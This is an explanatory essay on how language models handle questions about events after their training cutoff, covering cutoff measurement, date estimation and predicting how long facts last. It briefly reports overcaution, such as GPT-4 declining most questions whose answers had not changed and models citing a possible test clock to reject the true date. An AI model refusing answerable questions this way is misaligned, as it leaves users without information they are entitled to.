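# How language models should answer questions about events they may not have seen

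## Why a model may be unable to know whether something has happened

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a large body of writing that ends at some date. People then use the model for months or years, while elections take place, companies change their chief executives and people die. The model has no information about these events unless someone supplies it in the conversation or through a search tool. It may therefore have no way to know the answer to a simple question such as "Who is the mayor?", and often no way to tell that the answer has changed.

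### What training puts in, and where it stops

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) throughout a body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more likely. The model learns to complete "The capital of France is" correctly because many documents made that completion likely, not because someone entered the fact. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text for that model, including web pages that the company's crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026.

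Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good responses and then usually reward it for responses that people or other programs prefer. This stage mostly shapes behaviour, such as following instructions or declining a request. It can also add facts, but not easily. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews research that found that models take up new facts slowly in fine-tuning, that trying to add facts this way can make them invent others, and that a model fine-tuned on "A is B" does not learn from it that "B is A". *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model before post-training, describes a practical response, which was to work on getting lasting facts into pre-training and leave recent information to a search tool.

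Post-training teaches a model which year to name as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) followed two small open models, OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, through their training. Before post-training, the models named different years depending on the prompt, averaging between 2011 and 2016, with a confidence of around 5%. After the first step of post-training, they always named 2023, the year their training data ended, with a confidence above 50%.

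The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model has learned little or nothing from its training data. The definition can't be more exact because the data doesn't all end on the same date. OpenAI's reference page for programmers, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model a cutoff of 30 April 2026. But the web crawl ran into May, and the company says it last collected training data on 6 August, four weeks before the model's release in Europe. Some of that data is text that OpenAI generated with other models or had professionals write, which doesn't necessarily contain any news.

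Anthropic publishes two dates for each Claude model. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and lists the end of the training data separately. For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates fall in June 2026. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. Neither date guarantees what a model knows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers state a cutoff to warn users when answers may become unreliable, and a model may know of events from some months later. The release date is the firm limit, because most developers don't change a version's weights after release. Researchers can also measure a model's effective cutoff,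 the point at which its knowledge of a subject runs out, which may differ from the declared date.

### Why a model stays in use after its cutoff

A developer could keep training a finished model on new text, but this seldom happens on any scale. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that continued training of a large model is often impractical and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new material damages the model's existing knowledge or abilities. The model's knowledge therefore does not change until the developer releases a successor.

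So there is already a gap between a model's training cutoff and the present when the model is released. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, two months after its cutoff, and Anthropic has promised not to retire it before 1 September 2027, when the gap will be fourteen months. Older models have stayed in use for longer because businesses build software around a particular model and need time to switch. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists April 2026 as the retirement date for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024. In June 2026 the company's help page still listed Claude Opus 3, whose training data ends in August 2023. Switching to the newest model does not always help. By November 2026 Fable 5.2 had replaced Fable 5.1 as Anthropic's top model, but Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a cutoff of June 2026 for all four current models, the same as Fable 5.1's.

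### Four ways to be without the answer

In an invented example, a model has a knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2026 and no search tool. On 5 December 2026, three people ask it questions. The first asks who runs Corrick Instruments, whose chief executive was Joan Pickett throughout the model's training text. The second asks who won the election for mayor of Wexcombe, which the town had scheduled for 3 November. The third says that Daniel Orme, a retired botanist, died in September, and asks how to write a farewell letter to him for the memorial service. The model's training text describes Orme as alive.

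If someone had asked the question about Wexcombe in October, the event would not have happened yet. Nobody could have known the winner, so the model, like a well-informed resident, could only have offered a forecast.

By 5 December the town has voted and any resident can look up the winner, but the model doesn't know who won because the result came after its cutoff. The election is now an unseen event, meaning one that, if it happened, happened too late for the model to have learned of it in training. The definition includes "if" because the model may be unable to tell whether the event happened. Pickett may have left Corrick Instruments in August or may still work there, and the training text is the same either way. Unseen events can be awkward for a developer when they involve its own products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply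 with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Its next model, Claude Opus 5, had a cutoff in May, so Anthropic put an account of these events in that model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage, in which Anthropic writes that Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

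An event shortly before the cutoff can be nearly as hard to know about. People go on writing about an appointment or an election for years, in company reports, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions. A model whose training data stops a few weeks after the event gets only the first news stories, along with years of text describing the previous situation. If Pickett had resigned in mid-June 2026, only a handful of articles would have named her successor, compared with thousands of older pages naming Pickett. The same problem applies to events in the five months between Haiku 4.5's reliable cutoff and the end of its training data.

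Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that without this line, the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that he falsely claimed victory in 2020. But Opus 4.6's training data ran to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. If Willison's explanation is right, training data about even one of the most heavily reported events in the world had not fully overridden what the model learned from older data. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026.

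The remaining case arises when the model, which has no clock, does not know today's date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Anthropic's apps give Claude the date at the start of each conversation. Those prompts do not apply to the interface programmers use to connect their own software, so Claude lacks the date there unless the programmer supplies it. From its training text alone, the model cannot tell an election held last month from one due next month, because every document treats the vote as still to come. It also needs its temporal position, that is, its knowledge cutoff, today's date and the gap between the two.

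Models that are not given a date tend to behave as if it were still near the end of their training. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the current year, the answers fell within a year of the end of the post-training data. The researchers got a similar result when they had the models continue phrases such as "In 2024 there" and looked for the year at which the models switched from "was" to "is" or "will". Supplying a date only partly fixes this. A system prompt naming a different year changed the year that the models stated in 94.6% of trials, but moved the switch in tense to the right year in only 1.7%.

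Sometimes a model does not treat a question as being about the present. In an informal test, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, answered "Yes" to the title question and to a question about whether any mammoths were still alive in December. A person would take "December" to mean the most recent one. The test forced one-word answers from a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake in ordinary conversation.

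### How this differs from ordinary ignorance

In the ordinary case, a model doesn't know a fact because it never learned it or learned it badly. This kind of ignorance is often detectable. For example, if a model is asked for the birthday of an obscure botanist, it may spread its probability over many dates and give a different one each time.

The question about Corrick Instruments may leave no such trace. The model learned the chief executive's name correctly, from many documents that agree, and gives "Joan Pickett" a high probability every time. That probability reflects how well the model learned the fact, not necessarily whether the fact is still true. If Pickett left in August, the model gives a stale answer, one that was true at the cutoff but is false when given. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2022) attributes this problem to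 the fact that many facts have an expiration date, while most models learn from a snapshot of text collected at one moment. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Bartek and Mikolov, 2024) opens with the example "Who is the US President?", whose right answer depends on when someone asks.

A model can hold several answers to such a question at once. For example, Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examined how four open models choose between such answers. Niwa and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the year, then copied the model's internal state at the subject's name from one run into the other. The copied state made the answer for its own year more likely and the answer for the other year less likely, while answers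 for years in neither prompt hardly changed in likelihood. The models were therefore using the date to select among competing answers. The experiment included only facts that a model already got right for at least two different years, so it does not show how often this selection fails. The results do suggest why stating the date does not solve the problem of an unseen event. A prompt that begins "In December 2026" can steer the model towards the latest chief executive it has learned of, but it cannot supply a successor who appears nowhere in the training data.

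Outdated knowledge does the most harm when the question isn't about recent events. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model relied on US workplace standards, which have higher thresholds, and expressed no doubt. The European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, after the model's likely cutoff, which the researchers' measurements put in October 2023. The example is imperfect because a European limit does not repeal an American standard. Still, a factory doctor in Europe would have been given the wrong threshold and no hint that it needed checking.

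### The forms an answer can take

The model can reply to the question about Corrick Instruments in several ways. The percentage in the last row is only for illustration.

| Form | What it does | Reply to "Who runs Corrick Instruments?" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | States the last known fact as a present one | "Joan Pickett." |
| Refusal | Gives no substantive information about the question | "I can't tell you who runs the company." |
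| Conditional answer | States what follows if the event has happened and what follows if it has not | "If nothing has changed since June, Joan Pickett; if she has left, someone whose name I don't have." |
| Dated answer | Gives the last known fact with the date at which it was known | "At the end of June 2026 it was Joan Pickett." |
| Probability | Attaches a number to the claim | "There is about a 90% chance that it is still Joan Pickett." |

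Any of these forms except the refusal can also include a hedge, a word or phrase that makes a statement less confident, such as "probably" or "as far as I know". Developers also combine the forms. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), written for a model with the same cutoff as the one in the example, instructs the model to answer questions about current officeholders with the latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated and point the user to web search. For other events that may have happened after the cutoff, the model is to say that it often "can't know either way".

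Researchers use a broader term, abstention, for withholding a definite answer, but they do not all agree on what it covers. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer but treats it as a spectrum. Besides "I don't know", it counts presenting several views without preferring one, and answering cautiously with a disclaimer where the model perceives a risk. It also recognises partial abstention, as when a model says that it cannot answer and then offers a guess. Under a definition this broad, a benchmark might score the conditional answer about Pickett as an abstention, although that answer gives the user much more information than the refusal does.

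## Finding out what the model has seen and what date it is

To choose among these forms of answer, a model needs its knowledge cutoff and today's date. The developer has to estimate the cutoff, because the finished model does not record it anywhere, and give the model some way to work out the date. A model that places its cutoff too early withholds facts it learned in training. If it places the present too early, it describes past events, such as a finished election, as still to come.

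### Measuring the cutoff with news questions

LLMLagBench, a benchmark by Pęzik and colleagues, tests a model on dated news events to find the point at which its answers get worse. The researchers collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to draft about 8,400 questions from selected stories and kept 1,713, about seven per week. They threw out questions that a model could answer without having read the news, such as when Cinco de Mayo fell in 2021, but kept questions such as when the actor Adan Canto died.

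Every model gets the same instructions to answer concisely, not speculate, and write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The researchers put the scores in order of event date and run an algorithm named PELT, which divides the sequence into segments with different average scores. In the usual version of this method, the algorithm looks for the division that minimises

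(sum of each score's squared distance from its segment's average) + β × (number of changepoints)

where a changepoint is a boundary between segments and β is a fixed penalty for adding one. Suppose a model scores 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 on six successive questions. As a single segment, the scores average 1 and the sum is 6. A cut in the middle reduces the sum to 0 but costs β, so the algorithm makes the cut if β is less than 6. The penalty stops it from cutting around every lucky guess, and nobody has to tell it how many changepoints to expect.

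The table compares the developer's declared cutoff, the cutoff in the model's own output, and the measured cutoff for three well-known models. The last column shows the share of questions that the model refused in each successive segment.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Cutoff the model states | Measured changepoints | Refusals by segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Autumn 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 6.5% before, 77.0% after |
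| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 28.7%, then 46.8%, then 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 5.9% before, 32.2% after |

Grok-4 is the simple case. It averaged about 1.7 points until late 2024, then its score dropped and its refusals rose, at about the training cutoff that xAI declares. Only the cutoff the model gave for itself was wrong, by a year.

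Claude Sonnet 4's average fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pre-trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of later material. The refusal rates suggest instead that after February 2023 the model answered fewer questions, but no less well. If a refusal earns no points, it averaged about 1.75 on the questions it did answer, both before and after that month. At least a dozen of the tested models, from nine developers, also have a changepoint in February 2023. It seems unlikely that all nine companies ended a phase of training then, so a shared cause is more plausible, perhaps in the news questions or in the web data they all use.

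GPT-OSS-120B really did get worse. Its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before the declared cutoff, yet it still answered two thirds of the later questions. With an average of 0.19, at most 19% of those questions can have earned any points, so it answered about half or more of them wrong. A developer who trusted the declared date would let this model answer confidently about the first half of 2024, on which it has very little information.

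Refusal rates after the last changepoint range from 13% for Google's Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more likely to make up recent events. That holds within the Gemma 3 family, where the 27B version refused 46% of the time. But Mistral's small Ministral 8B refused 92% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 97%, so a developer's choices in post-training seem to matter at least as much as size. The instructions invite models to answer "I don't know", so they may refuse less often in ordinary conversation.

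The benchmark has some noise. A model has an even chance of guessing which of two players won a tennis semi-final. The scoring model may also give credit for a reasonable but outdated answer, for example that the boxer George Foreman, who died in March 2025, is still alive. One model that the researchers checked earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after the cutoff, too few to hide the drop.

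A bigger problem is that refusals can hide knowledge. If post-training has taught a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, the benchmark will identify that date as the cutoff even if the training data extends past it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a possible example. GPT-4o, which has a declared cutoff of October 2023, said that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly replied that they had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The paper cautions that the model may have guessed, since the press was already discussing the visit in October. A developer can test for this problem by repeating the benchmark with a later cutoff in the system prompt and checking whether the model's answers become more accurate or it only guesses more often.

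### Why estimates come out too early

An earlier method avoids refusals by not asking the model anything. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and measured it with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. The paper used monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. A model that learned mostly from the March 2020 versions should predict those best, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models seldom provide in full.

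For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the method gave March 2020. For newer models, the results were often years too early. The RedPajama models' training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet the models best predicted versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues traced this to new web crawls, which contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites. Software for removing duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so the old versions can outnumber the new one. In the researchers' example, someone asks a model with a 2023 cutoff for tax advice, unaware that most of what it learned about the tax code dates from 2022.

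Old copies are a problem for pages that people revise, but the problem with news is that people have only begun to write about the last few months before the cutoff. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions generated from each day's news and found that accuracy was already declining before the cutoff. From January 2020 to December 2024, it fell by 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a small 2021 model trained on these questions chose the right one of four options up to 80% of the time without any news articles, apparently from clues in the wording. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows, although it is harder to see how such clues would make accuracy decline over time.

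Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how this affects which events a model gives as the latest. They asked two small OLMo2 models, with training data ending in 2023, for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics or the newest British prime minister. Before post-training, the models gave the correct answer as of the end of 2023 4% of the time and a real but older answer 81% of the time. After post-training, they refused more than half of the questions and gave up-to-date answers to 25%.

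Models also tend to give too early a date when asked for their cutoff. Of the 23 models in Pęzik and colleagues' data whose developers had declared a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. Thin coverage of recent months can't explain all of this, since GPT-OSS-120B's answer was almost three years too early. It gave September 2021, which is the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and several unrelated models give that date too. They may have picked it up from the many ChatGPT conversations posted online, although nobody has tested that here.

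So a model that reasons about its own cutoff should lean towards a later date. If it remembers a lot about March 2026 and only a little about May, that little still shows that its data reached May, and the lack of anything from June is only weak evidence that the data stopped there. A developer can make this reasoning unnecessary by stating the cutoff in the system prompt. The GPT-4o example suggests that developers should choose that date carefully, because a date that is too early may make the model hold back what it knows, and one that is too late can encourage it to present guesses as memories.

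### What year the model takes it to be

The tense in which a model continues a phrase such as "In 2019 there" can show which year it treats as the present, even if it doesn't name one. Van Adrichem and colleagues recorded the probability of each possible next word. They defined the year implied by tense as the first year for which the present and future forms ("is", "are" and "will") are together more likely than the past forms ("was" and "were").

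The study tested 13 base models, meaning models before post-training, with 1 billion to 20 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of ten months. It was a year or two too early for eight models, correct for four, and too late for one. Including a month in the prompt reduced the average error to nine months but made one model wrong by five years.

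On the same 13 models, the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years on average. The comparison is a little unfair because they wanted to know which version of Wikipedia a model had absorbed, and this can be years older than the newest training data. The verb-tense method is better for finding where the training data ends, while perplexity is better for finding how recent the model's knowledge of a particular source is.

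The tense a model uses for a given year seems to follow from simple statistics of its training text. The researchers counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of OLMo2's training data, and those counts alone implied a present year close to the one the models implied. When the second stage of pre-training introduced a different mix of documents, the implied year moved later in both the counts and the models.

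Asking directly for the current year works differently, because the model picks up its answer from the years in the examples of good responses used in post-training. The researchers used ten prompts, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year. As the previous section described, models gave scattered answers to these before post-training and a single confident year afterwards. The researchers then repeated the first step of post-training on altered data. When they removed every example containing a year, the model settled on 2021, and when they shifted all the years by a fixed amount, its answer shifted with them.

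This explains why a date in the prompt has such uneven effects. The researchers told models "The current year is", followed by one of 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The 94.6% and 1.7% in the previous section come from an OLMo2-1B model that had seen such a line during post-training. An OLMo2-1B model that hadn't seen one gave the right year in 50.7% of trials and used the tense that matched it in 1.4%. These models switched tense somewhere between 2019 and 2030, whatever year the prompt named. Editing a model's internal numbers could change either the year it stated or the year at which it switched tense, but no edit changed both.

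Results varied among newer and larger models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B always correctly stated the year given in the prompt, and it switched tense at the right year in 53.3% of trials. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also always stated the year correctly, but switched tense at the right year in only 1.1% of trials. Google's Gemma 3 27B stated the correct year in only 29.6% of trials.

The 1.7% is less alarming than it looks for someone who designs answers to users, because no developer would ever supply most of the 351 years. A real system prompt names a date between a few months and about three years after the cutoff, and a model may do better with dates that close. In the one reported example near that range, the prompt named 2029 and the tense switched at 2029. When the prompt named 2041, the tense switched at 2024.

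The task also tests only which word fairly small models predict after "In 2031 there". An answer about the Wexcombe election would run to several sentences, and a model that reasons before answering can compare 3 November with today's date. The study did not test whether models with a date in the prompt get such comparisons wrong, but it does give a reason to check whether a model that correctly states that it is December 2026 then writes that the town "will elect" its mayor in November. A test of the date line should therefore check the tenses in longer answers as well as ask the model what year it is.

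### Estimating the date without a clock

The end of training, where models without a date tend to place the present, is almost the only date that can't be right, because nobody outside the company can use a model before its release. A better estimate comes from a simple sum:

today = knowledge cutoff + delay before release + time in use so far

The delay between a model's training cutoff and its release has ranged from a couple of months to over a year. It was two months for Claude Fable 5.1 and a little over four for its predecessor, which had a January 2026 cutoff according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. The dates that Pęzik and colleagues collected imply about seven months for Claude 3 Opus and thirteen for GPT-OSS-120B. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* finds that the delay has been shrinking, so a model that learned about typical delays from older examples will slightly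 overestimate its own.

The period of use is longer and harder to guess. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5 available until at least 9 June 2027, sixteen months after its cutoff. In June 2026, Anthropic still listed Claude Opus 3, which would have been wrong by 34 months if it assumed the current date was its August 2023 cutoff.

The invented model from the previous section has a cutoff at the end of June 2026. Suppose its prompt gives no date, and assume that it was released two to five months after the cutoff and is used for a year. The conversation then takes place between the start of September 2026 and the end of November 2027, with a midpoint in April 2027. The model should probably guess a little earlier than that, since people use a model most while it is new, and Fable 5.1 had a successor within three months. But some businesses will keep using it for years, so the date could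 also be later than November 2027. If asked "What year is it?", the model could sensibly answer "probably early 2027, though I have no clock and it could be late 2026 or well into 2028".

On 5 December 2026, that answer would be off by a month or two, while the habitual answer, June 2026, would be off by more than five months. A model that assumed it was June would also assume that the 3 November vote in Wexcombe hadn't happened yet. If every day in the fifteen-month range is equally likely, there is about an 86% chance that today is later than 3 November.

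Errors in the parts of the sum add together. A model that thinks its cutoff was in March when it was in June will place the present three months too early, even if it is right about the delay and the period of use. The two usual mistakes, placing the cutoff too early and ignoring the time since then, both make the estimate too early, so a model that is unsure of the date should guess later.

### Clues in the conversation and undated phrases

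The conversation often contains better evidence of the date than any estimate. A user may mention a date, paste an email or upload a file with a timestamp. Each of these sets an earliest possible date, so if the email is from 20 October 2026, today is 20 October or later. It doesn't set a latest date, because people also ask about old emails. A reference to a product or officeholder that the model doesn't recognize also suggests that some time has passed, but less precisely. The absence of such clues means very little, because most requests for a recipe or code would read the same in any year.

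In May 2026 the blogger sphelps tried to find out how well models use this sort of evidence. For the post *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, sphelps asked several models to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world after their cutoff, and to list what they could infer and how confident they were in each item. The models' system prompts contained the date, and the models found many other clues there. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated another model's release date from the digits at the end of its technical name. When running as a programming assistant on the user's computer, the same model noticed that the machine reported version 7.0 of the Linux kernel and concluded that this version had probably come out since its training, though it noted that the text might be a typo or a local peculiarity.

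Claude Opus 4.7 was highly confident that its prompt gave the date as 9 May 2026, but less confident that this was the real date, because it might be in a test with a frozen clock. Testers do freeze clocks, so the distinction is sound, but some models have wrongly used it to reject the true date. These were single conversations with a prompt that strongly encouraged clever deductions, and sphelps did not check the models' claims about their hidden instructions. They show that the models can use such clues when asked to, but not whether they do so unprompted when a user asks an ordinary question, such as who the mayor is.

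A cutoff date given earlier in the conversation can mislead the model, because the person may have switched models since then and the date may belong to a different one. Anthropic's system prompt for Fable 5.1 warns about this and says that earlier messages with "a different knowledge cutoff may be accurate". In that case, the model should not adopt the earlier date or apologise for it.

To interpret phrases like "this year", "the last World Cup" or "the current season", a model has to work from its estimate of today's date, not from the last such event in its training data. If someone asks on 5 December 2026 who won "the election in November", they almost certainly mean last month's. A model that assumes it is June 2026 will look back to November 2025 and may confidently name the winner of a different election.

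The informal test *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* suggests that some models don't work out which December is meant by counting back from a current date. GPT-4.1 answered with certainty that the people who ruled Germany "on the 7th of December" were Nazis, but gave that answer a probability of only 20% when the question named the 12th. This is probably because the model associates 7 December with the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A Gemini model that reasoned at length about whether mammoths were alive in December considered any December in the history of the species and the final December before they died out, but never the most recent December. These are odd questions, and a user who asks about the mayor gives a model much more help. Still, putting the year in the reply is a simple safeguard. If the reply begins "The election in November 2025 went to...", the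 user can see at once whether the model has assumed the wrong year.

### Whether developers should insert the date automatically

Most of this guesswork disappears if the software around the model adds today's date to the system prompt, as Anthropic's apps do. The software already has the date, adding it takes only a few words, and ordinary users can't be expected to know that a model has no clock. The results for OLMo2-1B suggest that developers should also include such lines in post-training, since doing so nearly doubled the share of trials in which the model stated the year from its prompt.

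Inserting the date automatically is more controversial when programmers connect their own software to a model. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, programmers object that the company adds text to their prompts, and say that their complaints have had no effect. One of them lists other default instructions, on tone and formatting, that reached GPT-5.2 in the same way. Their objection is reasonable, because someone who runs the same test on Monday and Friday wants the model to receive the same input both times. If the date in the prompt changes, a different score on Friday might come from either the programmer's own changes or the new date.

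Forecasting tests often ask a model to predict events that have already happened, and the true date can reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* uses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a model knows that it is 2025 and that the researchers already have the answer, it can infer that the answer is no. An automatic line with the true date would spoil the test, so researchers need to be able to set the date to 2021 or leave it out.

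A default date that programmers can see, replace and switch off meets both objections without leaving ordinary users with a model that lacks the current year. Chat apps can insert the date, since nobody is running a controlled test in them. They should also update it during long conversations, because someone who returns to a chat after three weeks would otherwise get answers based on the old date.

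Software can update a date line every day without anyone checking what has happened in the world, whereas inserted news becomes outdated just as training data does. Anthropic allows for this in the notice about export controls in Claude Opus 5's system prompt, which Willison reproduced. It warns that things may have changed since it wrote the notice, and tells the model to search for newer information if it can and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's website. A date line works best next to the model's cutoff, because the model can then calculate the gap between them. With "knowledge cutoff: end of June 2026" and "today: 5 December 2026" in its prompt, the model in the example can work out that it has missed a little over five months.

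## Estimating whether the event has happened

How much the time since the cutoff matters depends on the question. After five months, the capital of Alaska is almost certainly still Juneau. Corrick Instruments may have a new chief executive, although most companies keep theirs for years, and the Wexcombe election almost certainly has a result. Before answering, the model therefore needs to estimate roughly how likely it is that what it learned is still true, or that an expected event has happened.

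### Sorting questions by how their answers change

The Alaskan example comes from Dhingra and colleagues. Over twenty years the state's capital is unlikely to change, while its governor is "nearly impossible to predict", so a model should lose confidence in its answer about the governor much faster. The researchers tested small models on 86 fill-in-the-blank statements about future years. Some had answers that change often (the host city of a basketball all-star game), some rarely (the city an athlete plays in) and some never (the location of the Space Needle). A baseline model's confidence was about the same for every year and every kind of statement. Models that the researchers had trained further on news from 2010 to 2018 became less confident about later years, especially about answers that change often. Adding the year to each training text made the models lose confidence faster in facts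 that had changed before. The test is tiny and the models date from 2021, but the results suggest that a model can learn how often facts change from ordinary news, without anyone labelling the facts.

*FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) sorts the 600 questions in its FreshQA benchmark into four classes. The answers to never-changing questions almost never change, those to slow-changing questions typically change over several years, and those to fast-changing questions typically change within a year or less. The fourth class contains questions with a false premise, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. A model that places the present too early can mistakenly put questions about events after its cutoff in this class, because they seem to assume something that never happened.

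These classes describe how often an answer changes, but it also matters whether the answer changes on a known date. The table combines the two, and some of its examples come from FreshQA.

| How often the answer changes | On a known date | At any time |
|---|---|---|
| Once or never | Whether a 1927 novel is out of copyright in the United States | The capital of Alaska |
| Every few years | The mayor of a town with fixed terms | The chief executive of a company |
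| Within a year | The latest winner of an annual prize | An actor's most recent film |

FreshQA classifies a question about the copyright status of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* as never-changing, because the book entered the public domain in 2023 and will stay there. But a model with a 2021 cutoff would have learned that the book was still in copyright. A model's answer to a never-changing question can therefore be out of date if the fact became permanent after the model's cutoff.

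Researchers have trained programs to recognize questions whose answers change over time. For *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly from real users of a chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same and "mutable" if it changes. A small classifier trained on these labels scored 0.91 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 for random guessing. Of twelve general-purpose language models given the same task, Llama 3.1 70B did best with 0.87, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. All of these models are now old, but even then a program that took little compute could sort questions before the main model answered them.

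The classifier labelled evergreen questions as mutable about twice as often as it labelled mutable questions as evergreen. For example, it treated the area of Liechtenstein as changeable, an error that leads to needless caveats. It also treated the most popular social network and the number of works Stephen King has written as fixed, which leads to stale answers. Some questions can't be classified without information the model lacks. Questions about a person's career become evergreen once the person dies, so whether "How many books did Daniel Orme write?" has a permanent answer depends on whether Orme is still alive.

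### Predicting how long a fact will last

*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) trained a program to predict how long a fact lasts, which can distinguish a fact that lasts a year from one that lasts thirty, as a yes-or-no label cannot. The training examples came from news articles and from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended. The program turns a question and its answer into a statement, adds "lasting" and a blank, and predicts the duration that fills the blank. One version assigns probabilities to 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. For real search queries whose answers change, the paper's programs came within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average. The mean error was still above eight years, so some estimates must have missed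 by decades.

The predicted durations can then correct a model's confidence. In the researchers' illustration, a model trained in 2018 answers two questions in 2021. It is 90% confident about the world's tallest building, and the program gives a 5% chance that the record has changed hands in three years, so the confidence falls to about 85%. The model is also 80% confident about who sang the national anthem at the Super Bowl, but that answer has a 90% chance of having expired, which reduces the confidence to 8%. (The equation printed in the paper multiplies by the chance that the fact has expired. This is evidently a slip, since the illustration does the reverse.)

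Zhang and Choi tested the correction on 322 questions, of which 157 had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. For a model trained on 2018 answers, the error was 0.13 on 2018 answers and 0.26 on 2021 answers. Correcting for duration brought it back to 0.13. Most of the improvement came from lowering confidence in general, because subtracting the same amount from the confidence in every answer reduced the error to 0.18. The correction did not make this model's confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it did help a second system, which looked up answers in an old copy of Wikipedia.

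Even a crude estimate of duration is better than none. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions in 2023, it declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

### The chance that the old answer still holds

The simplest estimate multiplies two probabilities:

P(true now) = P(true at the cutoff) × P(unchanged since the cutoff)

The first factor covers ordinary mistakes and changes just before the cutoff that the model may have missed. The second depends on the kind of fact and how much time has passed. The formula leaves out the possibility that an answer changed and then changed back. This hardly matters for who a company's chief executive is, but it would matter for whether a mountain road is open.

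The simplest model of the second factor assumes that a change is equally likely at every moment. If a fact of this kind lasts T years on average, the chance that it survives t years is

P(unchanged) = e^(−t/T)

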